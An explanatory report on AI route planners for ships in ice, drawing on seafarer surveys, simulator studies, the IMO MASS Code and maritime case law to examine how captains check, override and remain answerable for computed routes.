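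The seafarers were commenting on ships that would do far more than recommend a route, so captains may set fewer conditions for a planner that only gives advice. A few of the conditions would still matter in ice. For example, if the planner fails halfway through the ice, the crew must still have the charts, data and skill to plan the rest of the voyage without it.

### What they want to keep in human hands

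Many of the Norwegian respondents objected to removing people from the ship. One wrote that automation should not become "an excuse to reduce safety staffing". Others asked who would maintain the equipment or evacuate the passengers, and how the ship would cope with a total power failure. One seafarer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves above 4 metres if it stayed off the "bad weather route" that crews use.

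The 1,009 officers who commented were part of Aalberg's larger survey of 2,016, and those with worries may have been more likely to comment. In the larger survey, officers strongly committed to their profession had less trust in the safety of future autonomous ships. The link was clearest among younger officers, but commitment explained little of the overall variation in trust. Aalberg suggests that some of the mistrust may come from an unspoken worry that seamanship and professional independence will count for less. If so, part of the resistance is about status, and evidence that the software is safe might not remove that part.

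People who reject one use of automation can accept another. *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 Nautilus Federation survey of almost 1,000 maritime professionals. Of those surveyed, 85% considered unmanned, remotely controlled ships a threat to safety, but more than 60% thought automation could make some parts of shipping safer if companies introduced it slowly and paid attention to how people would work with it.

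These answers suggest that most seafarers would accept a planner that recommends routes and oppose one that steers a ship with no crew. The surveys did not ask about a route that takes effect unless the captain objects. This arrangement would meet some of the respondents' demands, because it keeps a person on board with a formal right to decide. But if the company expects the ship to follow the route by default, seafarers who want to make the decision themselves might feel that it has already been taken from them.

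### What navigators did when software advised them

Seafarers often say that software would not change their minds. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) reports on an online survey about collision-avoidance advice, conducted between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half were captains or officers of the watch, and the rest included students.

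The participants imagined being the master of a ship whose watch officer had called them to the bridge too late. They looked at chart and radar images, wrote what they would do, and then saw the images again with a software assistant's advice and a simple explanation. The study used one straightforward encounter and one in dense traffic.

Participants' median rating of the assistant's trustworthiness was 3 on a five-point scale, which is neutral. They tended to disagree that it was deceptive or unreliable. They also tended to disagree that the advice had changed what they intended to do, with a median of 2.

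Most participants had already chosen the expected action, and the assistant's advice was always correct, so they had little reason to change their choice. Keeping it is therefore weak evidence of independence. Participants also said whether they would override the assistant if they disagreed with it, but they never saw a wrong recommendation, so the survey doesn't show whether they would have noticed one.

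Weber and colleagues observed 19 Swedish navigators in a simulator at Chalmers University of Technology. Each exercise had three ships, all controlled by people. In half the runs, the navigators had a tool from the Finnish company Wärtsilä that suggested changes of course or speed. Everyone described their plan before starting, and the researchers later compared it with the ship's track.

The advice probably influenced the manoeuvre in 11 of 29 cases. In 2 more the influence was possible or unclear, and in 16 the researchers saw none. Only 7 of all 58 runs, with and without the tool, ended in a completely different manoeuvre from the one planned, so some of the 11 must have been adjustments to the navigator's own plan. Other ships' unexpected movements may also explain some of the changes.

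Afterwards, the navigators called the tool a "consultant" or a "thought checker". One compared it to a co-pilot and added, "I don't always listen to the co-pilot." These descriptions fit the results reasonably well. The navigators didn't always follow the tool, but they followed it more often than one might expect from the Antwerp respondents' answers.

The order of good and bad suggestions also mattered. When the tool's suggestions differed from a navigator's plan early in an exercise, the navigator generally criticised the tool and soon stopped using it. When early suggestions matched the plan, navigators seemed more tolerant of later ones that did not. In ice, a captain might come to trust a planner on the easy first day of a voyage and still trust it when the ship reaches ridges that the planner handles badly. A captain might also stop trusting a different planner after one absurd waypoint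 near the port.

Officers on the Norwegian ferries dealt with automation more gradually. According to Aalberg's thesis, they seemed to adapt both the technology and their own working practices, using practical knowledge and improvisation. An officer who does this neither refuses the system nor accepts it as its designers intended, and a questionnaire could easily miss this kind of response.

People who say they want control may also want less of it once they can choose. Zoubir and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which users set the level of automation themselves. Many chose a high level and kept it there, even when the system was unreliable.

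### Captains and junior officers

These studies rarely report captains' answers separately. The Norwegian comments come from captains and mates together, and the participants in the Lübeck simulator group were pilots and channel controllers in training. Much of what we know about captains' preferences is therefore inferred from officers in general.

On the Canadian icebreaker, the captain differed from the crew mainly in what he knew. For example, he knew where ice pressure would build up in a particular bay when the wind came from a certain direction. A less experienced officer had trouble backing the ship straight along its track in the ice and said, "I just don't have the feel for the vessel like he does." The crew's cadet training hadn't covered ice navigation, and they learned it mostly by watching. Thistle and colleagues recommend adding simulator practice.

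A planner could help an inexperienced officer draw a sensible route but make it harder to learn why the route is sensible. One Antwerp respondent thought the assistant would give young officers confidence in choosing the safest action. Another feared that they would no longer learn to judge traffic for themselves, and a third that the watch officer "would stop thinking by himself". In Lübeck, some participants worried that less experienced seafarers would accept a route that others would never sail.

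These surveys offer little evidence that junior officers trust software more. The Antwerp researchers found no statistically significant difference in trust by age or time at sea, but their smallest experience group had only 5 people, so they could have missed a real difference. One of the less experienced Swedish navigators was "fairly against adding systems and screens" and wanted the existing ones better integrated. Inexperience may still lead people to depend on software, whatever they say about trust, as perhaps happened with the deck ratings in Turku.

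### Captains' judgement also varies and errs

Captains' preferences don't establish which route is safest. Aalto University describes interviews with only four ice navigation officers, who had between 15 and 43 years at sea, about how they judge whether a ship needs an icebreaker. They broadly agreed on what matters, including ridged ice, the weather, and the ship's engine power and ice class, but ranked these factors differently. Two captains with the same information could therefore call for an icebreaker at different times, and at least one of them would be too early or too late.

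Musharraf accepts that intuition can make captains too cautious or too confident, and that their decisions vary with experience and tolerance of risk. Software can compare thousands of past voyages and apply the same standard to each ship. It can also make sure a captain under pressure doesn't forget an important factor. On the Canadian icebreaker, one captain held much of the local knowledge, and a replacement might not have it. A planner that included this knowledge could keep it on board after that captain left.

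But Musharraf also points out that severe ice events are rare, so a model may have too few examples of the situations where a mistake would do the most harm. Experienced captains notice the sound of ice against the hull or a change in the ship's vibration, which software working from ice charts cannot detect. Software may therefore judge better in routine conditions and people in unusual ones. This is plausible, but the interviews collected people's accounts of how they decide and did not check whether they decided correctly.

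The Swedish simulator study tested one kind of judgement by having qualified navigators predict, before each exercise, how the other ships would manoeuvre. They were right in 48 of 109 cases, partly right in 19 and wrong in 42. Some mistakenly thought that another ship was overtaking theirs and therefore had to keep clear. These errors seldom upset the navigators' own plans, and predicting what another ship will do is a different task from reading ice.

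People who want more automation often argue from accident statistics. *From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which human error accounts for between 60% and 96% of maritime accidents, depending on the period and the waters. Such a wide range is a reason for caution. The figures also leave out the accidents that crews prevented, and they don't show that software would have avoided the ones that happened.

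Seafarers' preferences matter to safety because crews may abandon a tool that doesn't suit their work. But a tool can satisfy them without improving the route. The Lübeck participants felt more in control when they could edit a route, though some of their edits may have made it worse. Someone would have to record the routes that ice captains refused, and the ice that ships later met there, to find out whether the captains were right to refuse them.

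## How a captain checks, changes and overrides a route

Suppose a loaded cargo ship is about to leave Kemi, at the northern end of the Gulf of Bothnia, in late February. A route planner recommends a 40-nautical-mile lead on the Finnish side of the gulf, which should save several hours. A captain has three chances to act on such a route: before sailing, when conditions change on the way, and on the bridge while the ship follows the waypoints. The later the captain acts, the fewer ways out of the ice the ship is likely to have.

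The captain's options also depend on where the planner is. If it is on board, the officers can change an input and run it again. If it is ashore, a company employee or a software agent sends a finished plan, and the captain replies.

| | Planner on board | Plan sent from shore |
|---|---|---|
| Before sailing | The officers run the planner and edit the waypoints | The captain accepts the plan, asks for changes or rejects it |
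| Under way | The watch officer runs the planner again with new ice data and calls the captain | The office or its software sends a revised plan, or the captain asks for one |
| On the bridge | An officer takes over from the autopilot | An officer takes over, unless people ashore have control of the ship |

### Approval before sailing

The officers can first check the planner's inputs: the age of the ice data, the ship's draught and ice class, and what the planner is minimising. They can then compare the waypoints with the ice chart, the depths and any notices the software may not include. On the Kemi voyage, the captain would want to know when somebody last observed the lead and which wind would close it. A westerly wind pushes ice towards the Finnish coast, so a lead on that side could close.

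The captain can also test the recommendation by changing one setting at a time. If the officers exclude the lead from the plan and the next best route takes only half an hour longer, the captain loses little by staying out of it. If the route changes completely when they reduce the ship's assumed speed by one knot, the recommendation depends on a narrow margin. This works only if the planner lets the crew change these settings.

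Researchers are also trying to make software answer such questions directly. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) covers contrastive explanations, which compare a proposed manoeuvre with an alternative the user might have expected. The researchers asked four experienced mariners for early feedback on using these explanations to monitor a collision-avoidance system. In the simulation, the system had the exact position of every other ship. A captain in ice might want a similar comparison between the lead and the Swedish side of the gulf, but the planner would have much less information about either.

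When the plan comes from shore, the captain may have little to examine beyond the waypoints and an arrival time. Propel, ZeroNorth's agent for ordinary ocean voyages, drafts such plans and exchanges messages about them with the captain. MarineLink's *ZeroNorth Launches Agentic AI Solution for Maritime Operations* (2026) gives the vendor's account, which does not mention ice and has no figures on how often captains reject a plan. By August 2026, ZeroNorth's staff had used Propel for three months, and the company was giving early access to three customers, including Cargill.

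For the captain in Kemi, accepting a plan like this might take a one-word reply. Moving two waypoints would take longer, because the captain has to describe the change, wait for a new version and check it. Rejecting the plan may take longest, because the ship then needs another plan. A tired captain an hour before departure might accept a route that they would have changed in ECDIS in two minutes. A company could avoid this by letting captains edit the waypoints themselves and send back the edited route.

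The captain also has to check what the agent did with the reply. If the captain writes "Concerned about the lead if the wind turns westerly", a colleague ashore might telephone to discuss the warning. An agent might instead move the route, or it might record the comment and leave the lead in the plan. The captain can find out which only by reading the new version.

According to MarineLink, Propel will eventually handle actions within boundaries that operators define. It matters to a captain whether those boundaries let a plan take effect without a reply. If a company treated silence as consent and the satellite connection failed, a plan could be approved without the captain ever seeing it.

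The IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) is a non-mandatory safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships, in effect since 1 July 2026. Under its voyage-planning provisions, a navigation system should be unable to use a voyage plan, or any change to it, until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. If the system drew up the plan itself, it should also present the plan in a form the master can approve.

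Such a system should have all the nautical and hydrographic data it needs to plan the voyage. The provision does not name ice data, although a plan for leaving Kemi in February could hardly be safe without them. A flag administration (the authority in the ship's country of registration) could reasonably require ice data when it approves the system.

### Replanning under way

The captain approves the route through the lead, and the ship sails. The planner predicted 9 knots for the 30 nautical miles before the lead, but the ship makes only 5 and will take 6 hours to get there instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes. The plan assumed the lead would be open at the original arrival time, so the captain now needs to reconsider the route even if the ice chart has not changed.

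The low speed also suggests that the ice data are wrong or that the ship model overestimates the ship's speed in ice. Rerunning the planner with a new ice chart would correct only the first error. If the ship model is wrong, the planner will also predict too high a speed inside the lead, and the officers should lower the predicted speed before they recalculate.

A crew can decide before sailing which conditions will make it reconsider the route. The captain might leave an order to be called if the speed stays below 6 knots for half an hour, or if the wind turns westerly before the ship reaches the lead. This still depends on the people on watch, and on the *Nansen Explorer* one of them missed the captain's night order. Under the IMO's MASS Code, an autonomous navigation system should itself alert the master when conditions require the ship to leave the voyage plan. It should also keep the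 ship within predefined limits around the planned route. In ice, those limits would have to be wide enough for officers or software to steer around floes without repeatedly setting off an alarm.

Software ashore can replan a route much more often than a crew would. If an office sends a new version every six hours, the captain receives 16 in four days. Most of the changes may be trivial, so the captain could easily skim past one that sends the ship into a closing lead (a channel of open water that the ice is shutting). It would help if each version showed what had changed and why.

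Frequent revisions can also leave the ship and the office looking at different plans. If the ship follows version 4 while the office watches version 5, the office will see a deviation that the captain never made. Under the IMO's MASS Code, people should not be able to control a ship from two places at once, and displays on board and ashore should show where the ship is being controlled from. A company could prevent similar confusion over voyage plans by showing the ship and the office the version that the captain last approved.

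The office may have a newer satellite image than the bridge, but the officers can see the ice around the ship. Suppose the image shows a 40-mile lead open, but the ship's radar shows ice across its entrance. The captain has good reason to believe the radar, because the ice may have moved since the satellite passed. But radar detects ice poorly beyond a few miles, so the captain depends on the office, an ice service or another ship to learn whether the far end of the lead is open.

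### Taking over on the bridge

In close ice an officer often steers by hand and can leave the planned track without any special action. When the autopilot is following the waypoints, somebody has to notice the problem and take over. *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) describes a simulator experiment on collision avoidance in which the ship likewise followed a proposed manoeuvre unless the navigator intervened. The navigator had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre. At 10 knots, a ship travels about 310 metres in 60 seconds.

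The IMO's MASS Code defines override as taking over control of functions or systems that are under autonomous or remote operation. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, since deleting a waypoint from an advisory plan would not count. People should be able to override the navigation system from anywhere they can control the ship's navigation. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. If it ran through the same software as the autopilot, a fault could disable both.

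A captain may take control successfully and still be unable to move the ship, because ice can hold it even at full power. When an autonomous ship can no longer stay within its operating limits, it should enter what the Code calls a fallback state, chosen in advance to keep the ship and others out of further danger. That state might be to stop in calm open water, but a ship that stops in a closing lead may become trapped and drift with the ice, so its designers would need a different fallback there.

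If people ashore can steer the ship, the officers on board may also have to take control back from them. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces*, reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely controlled ships and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. Taking control back as the ice closes in would be both a handover and an emergency, and the officer would need to know immediately what the engine and rudder were doing.

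### Does the MASS Code cover an advisory planner?

The IMO's Code for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) probably doesn't apply if the planner only recommends routes to officers on an ordinary crewed ship. According to its preamble, enhanced automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. The technology must be autonomous or remotely operated, and it must augment or replace functions that the crew would otherwise perform. The Code also applies only when the flag administration considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. If officers check a recommended route and steer the ship themselves, the existing rules on voyage planning still work.

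Read literally, however, the definitions could cover a planner that analyses ice data and computes a route. "Autonomous" covers processes that determine control actions without human intervention, and "control action" includes analysing information. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), which discusses an advanced draft, treats replacing the crew's functions as the main test. The adopted preamble also includes technology that augments those functions, which could cover more systems.

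The Code lists voyage planning among the functions that may be autonomous, and it can apply to a single function while a crew handles the rest. A planner that sent its waypoints straight to the autopilot would therefore be much more likely to fall under the Code than one that sent them to the captain. The Code does not cover government ships used only for non-commercial service, which would exclude many icebreakers.

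The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. That requirement probably does not apply directly to an advisory route planner, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include navigation at sea and the Act leaves marine equipment largely to separate EU rules.

Where the IMO's MASS Code applies, the people managing the ship should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions as appropriate, and intervene or override it. They should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take control. The software principles add that the software should be explainable and provide accurate, timely and unambiguous information. People should be able to check its output at any time and take over soon enough to minimise risk. Auditors should be able to trace the software to the organisations that develop,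 deploy or operate it.

The Code does not specify how many minutes count as "ample time", which is sensible because turning to avoid another ship and deciding to enter a lead require very different amounts of time. Friedman sees a deeper difficulty in the draft, which defined autonomous functions as working without human intervention but also required human oversight. A ship could perhaps satisfy both if software acted alone in normal conditions while people stayed ready to take over, but those people would have to stay alert through long periods when the software needed no help.

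The legal scholar Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that a person who only receives or confirms a system's output is not exercising oversight. He warns of a "capability gap", in which someone is responsible for operating the ship but lacks the information, time, authority or means to do so. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Before then, Neves da Luz wants trials to include lost connections and attempts to override the system under time pressure. He thinks people may learn more from near misses and failed interventions than from routine voyages.

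### When an override comes too late

The Kemi voyage shows how a captain can still have the right to override a route when overriding it would no longer help. Suppose the ship enters the 40-mile lead at 10:00 and makes 8 knots, so it should come out at 15:00. The wind is forecast to turn westerly at 18:00, which leaves a three-hour margin. If the wind turns at 14:00 instead, the ship will still have 8 miles to go when the ice begins to close.

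At that point the captain can go on, turn back or stop, but the ship may become beset in any case. The captain could have avoided this by refusing the lead before 10:00, or perhaps by turning back in the first hour or two. When approving the route, the captain should therefore ask how wrong the forecast could be before the ship got into trouble. A planner that displays only the expected arrival time does not show this.

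The captain also needs to see the ice data behind the route, and the date and time of that data should be as easy to find as the route itself. If the satellite link drops, the planner may keep showing a lead as open while it closes. While the link is down, the officers may be able to enter the ice they observe and recalculate the route if the planner is on board, but they would have only the last plan they received if it is ashore. Before the ship enters an area with poor coverage, it would make sense to download the latest ice chart and forecast, and at least one alternative route.

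The IMO's MASS Code requires someone to monitor the connection quality of ships operated from shore and to have measures ready in case the connection fails. A crewed ship with an advisory planner may have no such measures in place when its connection fails. The captain then has full control of the ship but may know less than the office on shore about the ice ahead.

### Having somewhere else to go

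A captain can refuse a route more easily when another is available. On the Kemi voyage, the alternative might be a channel that an icebreaker opened the previous day. In very cold weather the channel can freeze shut within hours, so it may be closed by the time the captain wants to turn back. The crew would need to know when somebody last saw it open and how long it was likely to stay open.

The choice of fuel or cargo can also rule out an alternative route before the ship sails. If the company loads only enough fuel for the shortest route and a small reserve, the captain may be unable to take the longer one. The planner could help by calculating both routes and the fuel needed for the longer one. In the experiment by Madsen and colleagues, two of the seven participants wanted the software to offer several actions in order of priority. Including a second route in the plan would also mean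 the captain doesn't have to draw one under pressure.

Sometimes the only alternative to the planned route is to wait for an icebreaker. Waiting may be safe near a port but dangerous in drifting ice, so the captain has to know whether an icebreaker is available before relying on one.

### Skill when the advice runs out

An inexperienced captain may recognise a bad route but not know how to handle the ship after leaving it. Soper (2022) tested a related problem in an ice simulator in *An Investigation of the Influence of a Decision Support System*. Participants had 30 minutes to clear drifting ice from the water where an offshore production vessel would launch its lifeboats. Soper compared 18 inexperienced participants, who could get advice from software that drew on earlier runs and expert interviews, with 18 participants who had no such help.

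Participants with the software tended to adopt the experts' strategies but did not perform significantly better than those without it. The groups were small, so the experiment may have missed a small benefit. Even for the measure on which the software seemed to make the most difference, the experiment had only about a 69% chance of detecting an effect of that size, below the 80% minimum Soper wanted.

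The software needed two minutes of data before it could match a participant's approach to earlier runs. If a participant asked for help in the first 30 seconds, it showed one of three good strategies at random. The participant could easily have mistaken this for advice about the situation. Soper had kept below-average runs out of the software to avoid giving bad advice, so the experiment cannot show whether novices would have recognised bad advice.

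*An Analysis of Factors Influencing Ice Management Performance* combined three experiments, apparently including this one, and found that the software improved performance, but by less than experience or training did. Thistle (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Effects of Simulator Training on Ice Management Performance*, cites an earlier experiment in which experienced seafarers did better on average than inexperienced cadets. Clearing ice and following a route both require controlling a ship in moving ice, and a captain who takes over from a planner has to do that without its help.

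Some seafarers fear that people will lose practice if software does the routine work. A company could have its officers plan a few voyages without the software each winter and compare the results, so that they have some recent experience if the planner fails.

### The cost of saying no

A captain who expects trouble over every late arrival will probably refuse fewer routes. If the captain of the Kemi ship avoids the lead and arrives five hours late, the office can see the delay but may never learn that the lead closed that afternoon.

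To judge fairly a captain's decision to override a route, a company needs the captain's reason and the information available at the time, as well as a later ice chart, which can show what happened. It should also examine some routes that captains accepted, because otherwise a captain who followed a bad route and was lucky might look better than one who refused it. It is unclear how many companies review decisions this way, or how often they penalise a captain for leaving a computed route.

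Under the IMO's MASS Code, systems should keep data for at least 30 days, with enough detail to reconstruct the ship's operations and the software's decisions. That minimum may be too short for a commercial dispute that begins after the voyage. Neves da Luz counts such records among the conditions for control, because they can show whether a person had a realistic chance to intervene. An ordinary ship with an advisory planner could keep the same kind of record, even though the Code does not apply to it.

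### Tests with poor advice

The experiment by Madsen and colleagues deliberately included poor advice. Seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, imagined they were supervising eight ships from a remote centre. When a ship signalled a problem, they went to its simulated bridge and had to assess the situation quickly. Each student handled eight traffic situations based on real ones in a fjord in western Norway.

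An experienced navigator had prepared the proposed manoeuvres, but the students thought they came from software. In four of the eight situations, the proposal would not have caused a collision but was worse than another available manoeuvre, so the students should preferably have changed it.

Afterwards, the students rated the system on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 61 for reliability and 58 for trustworthiness, although half the advice had been poor. Comfort with relying on the system for critical decisions was lower, averaging 44. One student gave it 98 for reliability and another 19. Two students said none of the suggestions had been misleading.

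These answers suggest that some students failed to recognise poor advice. Madsen and colleagues do not report how often the students followed it, so we cannot calculate a rate of over-reliance. The sample was very small, and the students had much less experience than most captains. The poor suggestions were still safe, which made them harder to spot and less dangerous to accept than a route into closing ice.

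In one situation, two ships approached from the right. The proposed route passed behind the first ship and then turned left to keep farther from the second, but students read this as a plan to pass ahead of both. All seven wanted to run the situation forward and see the result. The Wärtsilä tool that Weber and colleagues tested in Sweden already had a "play ahead" function. In ice, a similar function could show a lead narrowing as the ship moved through it, although the display would be wrong if the ice forecast was wrong.

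Weber and colleagues did not give their navigators deliberately bad advice. In 40 of 55 cases, the tool's main suggestion was the same type of manoeuvre that the navigator had already planned. In the other 15, the navigator clearly disagreed with it. We therefore cannot tell from the study how often navigators would have followed seriously mistaken advice.

The tool made one debatable suggestion, to turn left for a ship approaching head-on 12 nautical miles away. Only one navigator had considered this. Turning left would have kept the ship away from land and other traffic, but the collision regulations call for both ships to turn right when they meet head-on. If the other ship had turned right, the two could have headed towards the same water. A planner for ice could similarly choose a route that looks sensible for one ship but conflicts with what an icebreaker or another ship is about to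 do.

People may be worst at catching errors when the software is usually right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of military cadets and the general public, cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more over-reliance errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Trainers could include bad routes in a simulator so that captains practise finding them.

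Captains can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good route. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A high number of overrides therefore does not prove that captains are supervising a planner well. Someone has to check whether the routes they rejected were bad ones.

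Better equipment may not be enough either. *An experimental simulation study of advanced decision support system for ship navigation* (2009) compared an integrated navigation system with a conventional bridge by having 22 two-person teams use both in a simulated fairway. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in workload, performance or how the participants felt. The equipment is now old, but the result is a reason to test whether a new display helps crews before assuming it does.

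It is unclear whether any official casualty report describes a crew that got into trouble in ice by following supplied waypoints or a forecast. The closest well-documented comparison is the 1995 grounding of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* in ice-free water off Massachusetts. Its satellite positioning receiver had lost its signal and begun estimating the ship's position, and the autopilot continued to steer by those estimates.

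Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) note in *On Your Watch* that the investigators faulted the watch officers for failing to act despite repeated indications. The paper cites research showing that people monitor automation poorly and tend to rely on warnings instead of checking manually. A crew whose planner kept showing a lead that had closed could make a similar mistake. To judge that crew fairly, an investigator would need to know which version of the route the captain approved, how old its ice data were and what the officers could see from the bridge.

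## What the captain may refuse and why the captain remains answerable

A captain who has the time, information and controls to leave a computed route may still hesitate because a company or charterer expects the ship to follow it. International safety rules protect a captain who refuses a route on safety grounds. Commercial contracts are stricter about what counts as a good reason, and a refusal without one can cost the shipowner money.

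### Decisions that nobody may block

The main protection is SOLAS regulation V/34-1. As shipinspection.eu quotes it, the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person shall not prevent or restrict the master" from taking or executing decisions that, in the master's professional judgement, are necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. The British government's guidance note *MGN 610 MF Amendment 1* reduces this to one line in a table, an instruction not to compromise the master's discretion.

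The regulation relies on the master's own judgement, so a captain doesn't have to convince the office before turning away from a lead. The word "professional" presumably means another competent captain should be able to recognise the reasons.

National rules may be worded differently. *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* protected decisions necessary for "the safe navigation of the ship" and applied to foreign ships in United Kingdom waters. That wording did not mention the environment, but it might have covered a decision to avoid hull damage when nobody's life was in danger.

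It is less clear how the SOLAS regulation applies to a route planner. The company that installs the software is a "person", though the software itself is not. Suppose the company allows only its office to change the planner's waypoints, which the autopilot follows. A captain who wanted to avoid a lead would have to switch to manual steering and might then have no usable plan on the screen. This setup arguably restricts the captain in executing a safety decision, even though nobody ashore gave an order.

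The regulation less clearly covers a message from the office asking why the ship is late, even if the message discourages the captain from refusing the next route. The message arrives after the decision, and a company has legitimate reasons to ask. The regulation also doesn't obviously protect a captain whose company doesn't offer another contract.

The phrase "any other person" seems broad enough to include an ice office or an icebreaker's commander. A captain who refuses an icebreaker's instruction for safety reasons may still lose its help, so the legal right to refuse could be of little use to a ship that can't move through the ice alone.

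The International Safety Management (ISM) Code contains the IMO's rules on how shipping companies manage safety. Section 5.2 requires the company to state in its safety management system that the captain has overriding authority and responsibility for decisions about safety and pollution prevention, and may ask the company for help. The captain can point to this statement when somebody in the office objects.

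The IMO carries the principle over into its MASS Code, though in fairly soft language. When a company writes its procedures for an autonomous or remotely controlled ship, the factors it should consider include "maintenance of the principle of the overriding authority of the master" and the emotional pressure and stress on the people involved.

### The longer way across the Pacific

The *Hill Harmony* case shows the limits of the captain's freedom. The ship was a bulk carrier on time charter, meaning that a charterer hired the ship and its crew for a period and told them where to trade, while the owner still employed the crew. Under such a contract, the charterer directs the ship's "employment" and the owner, through the captain, is responsible for its navigation. The parties disputed which of these covers the choice of an ocean route.

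According to *The Hill Harmony*, a note in a maritime law journal, the ship made two loaded voyages from Vancouver to Japan in the first half of 1994. The UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony*, an account by an insurer of shipowners, explains that the charterers ordered the ship to take the shortest route, the northern great circle, on the advice of Ocean Routes, a weather-routing firm. The master had met heavy weather on a similar voyage some months earlier and took a longer route farther south both times. This added about 7.7 days to the first voyage, according to *Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, another journal note.

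Arbitrators decided for the charterers, but two courts then decided for the owners. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, restored the arbitrators' award on 7 December 2000, according to the Law Gazette. Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001) quotes two of the judges. Lord Bingham held that charterers may direct the route as well as the destination, subject to safety and the terms of the charter. Lord Hobhouse did not accept a preference for calm water as a good reason to refuse a route, since ships are built to sail safely in heavy weather.

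The evidence against the master was unusually strong. Over three months, 360 ships had taken the northern route. The arbitrators had found that the master's ship was fit to take it and that the master had no rational justification for refusing.

Lord Hobhouse also said that the master stays responsible for the safety of the ship, crew and cargo, and may refuse an order from the charterers that exposes the ship to a risk the owners have not agreed to bear. In extreme situations, the master must refuse.

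This case is in some tension with SOLAS. The regulation protects the master's professional judgement, whereas the online summary *Whistler International Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd (The Hill Harmony)* reports that the master's own perception of safety did not settle the matter. One way to reconcile them is to treat SOLAS as a rule about who may stop the captain, which would leave the captain free to refuse a route even if the charter required the owner to compensate the charterer for the lost time. The *Hill Harmony* gives little guidance on a captain whose fear was reasonable but mistaken, because the arbitrators found no rational basis for the master's choice in that case.

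In ice, a charterer could make a similar argument with AIS data. If the planner recommends the lead on the Finnish side of the Gulf of Bothnia, and 20 ships have used it in the past two days, the charterer could fairly ask why the ship from Kemi should not. But those 20 ships may have been stronger, and they passed before the wind changed, so their tracks are weaker evidence than 360 crossings of an ocean where every ship meets much the same sea.

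The maritime blog post *Can time charterers direct the route that a ship takes* argues that once a ship on the charterer's route meets a hazard such as ice, the matter becomes navigational and the master may find a safer way. The post is a weak source, and its rule would help little in a lead, because a ship that has already met the closing ice may be unable to leave. Lord Hobhouse's wording is more useful to a captain because it refers to exposure to a risk, and a captain can be exposed to the risk of closing ice before seeing any.

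If the captain refuses a charterer's order to take the ship through the lead, the outcome probably depends on the captain's reason. The answers below are based on an interpretation of the *Hill Harmony*, and a charter's wording could change any of them.

| Captain's reason | How an arbitrator might see it |
|---|---|
| The captain prefers open water | Weak, if similar ships are using the lead safely |
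| Another route would save fuel | Weak, because a time charterer normally pays for the fuel and can choose to spend it |
| A westerly wind may close the lead before the ship is through | Stronger, if the captain kept the forecast and worked out the margin |
| Radar shows ice across the entrance | Strong, particularly if the ship's class or power is low |

Either side in such a dispute can use the planner. The charterer can present the recommended route and its arrival time, and the captain can present a second calculation showing that the ship would be caught in the ice if the wind turned two hours early. A captain who had only the waypoints, without access to the planner, would have to make that argument from memory or by hand.

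### What an ice clause adds

Owners and charterers can agree in advance on some of what the captain may refuse by including an ice clause in the charter. BIMCO, a shipping association that publishes standard contracts, has one for time charters. Under its 2005 wording, the ship doesn't have to force its way through ice. It may follow icebreakers if the owners have approved this beforehand, taking account of the ship's size, construction and class.

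The ship also doesn't have to enter or stay in an icebound port or area, or one where the authorities have withdrawn, or are about to withdraw, lights and buoys because of ice. The clause gives the master sole discretion to judge whether ice creates a risk that the ship won't get safely in or out. If the master thinks the ship may freeze in or suffer damage at the port, it may go to the nearest safe, ice-free place and wait for new instructions. The charterer pays for delays and detours caused by ice and keeps paying to hire the ship.

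An ice clause in the charter can change who pays for a captain's caution. Suppose the hire is $24,000 a day and the captain's detour around the lead takes five extra hours, so the lost time is worth $5,000. If ice caused the detour, a clause like BIMCO's makes the charterer pay. Without the clause, the owner may have to pay unless the captain had a good enough safety reason. An owner with the clause therefore has less reason to press the captain to go through the lead.

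Phrases such as "force ice" still leave room for disagreement. A planner's speed map might show that the ship can make 6 knots through an area of light ridges. The charterer could argue that a ship moving at 6 knots is sailing normally, and the captain could answer that it is breaking ice all the way. The ship performance model can't settle what the owners agreed to do, because it only estimates what the ship can do.

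A charterer who pays extra for a ship of high ice class would probably not accept the standard wording for a Baltic winter, because they hired the ship to get through ice. The parties can then write their own limits, such as a minimum ice class for escorted work or a maximum ice thickness. They could also agree on which ice data and planner to use as evidence, which might prevent some arguments. But a captain should be wary of a clause that treats the planner's output as final, because a refusal could then be judged on faulty ice data.

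### A person in charge of every ship

A captain who has authority over a ship must also answer for it. Under article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), each country must exercise effective control over the ships that fly its flag. It must make sure that every ship is in the charge of a suitably qualified master and officers, and it must hold an inquiry into certain serious accidents on the high seas.

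Under Article 97, only the flag state or the accused person's own country may bring penal or disciplinary proceedings after a collision or other navigational incident on the high seas. Only the state that issued a master's certificate may withdraw it. These articles are written for a person with a name, a nationality and a certificate, so they do not fit an AI route planner.

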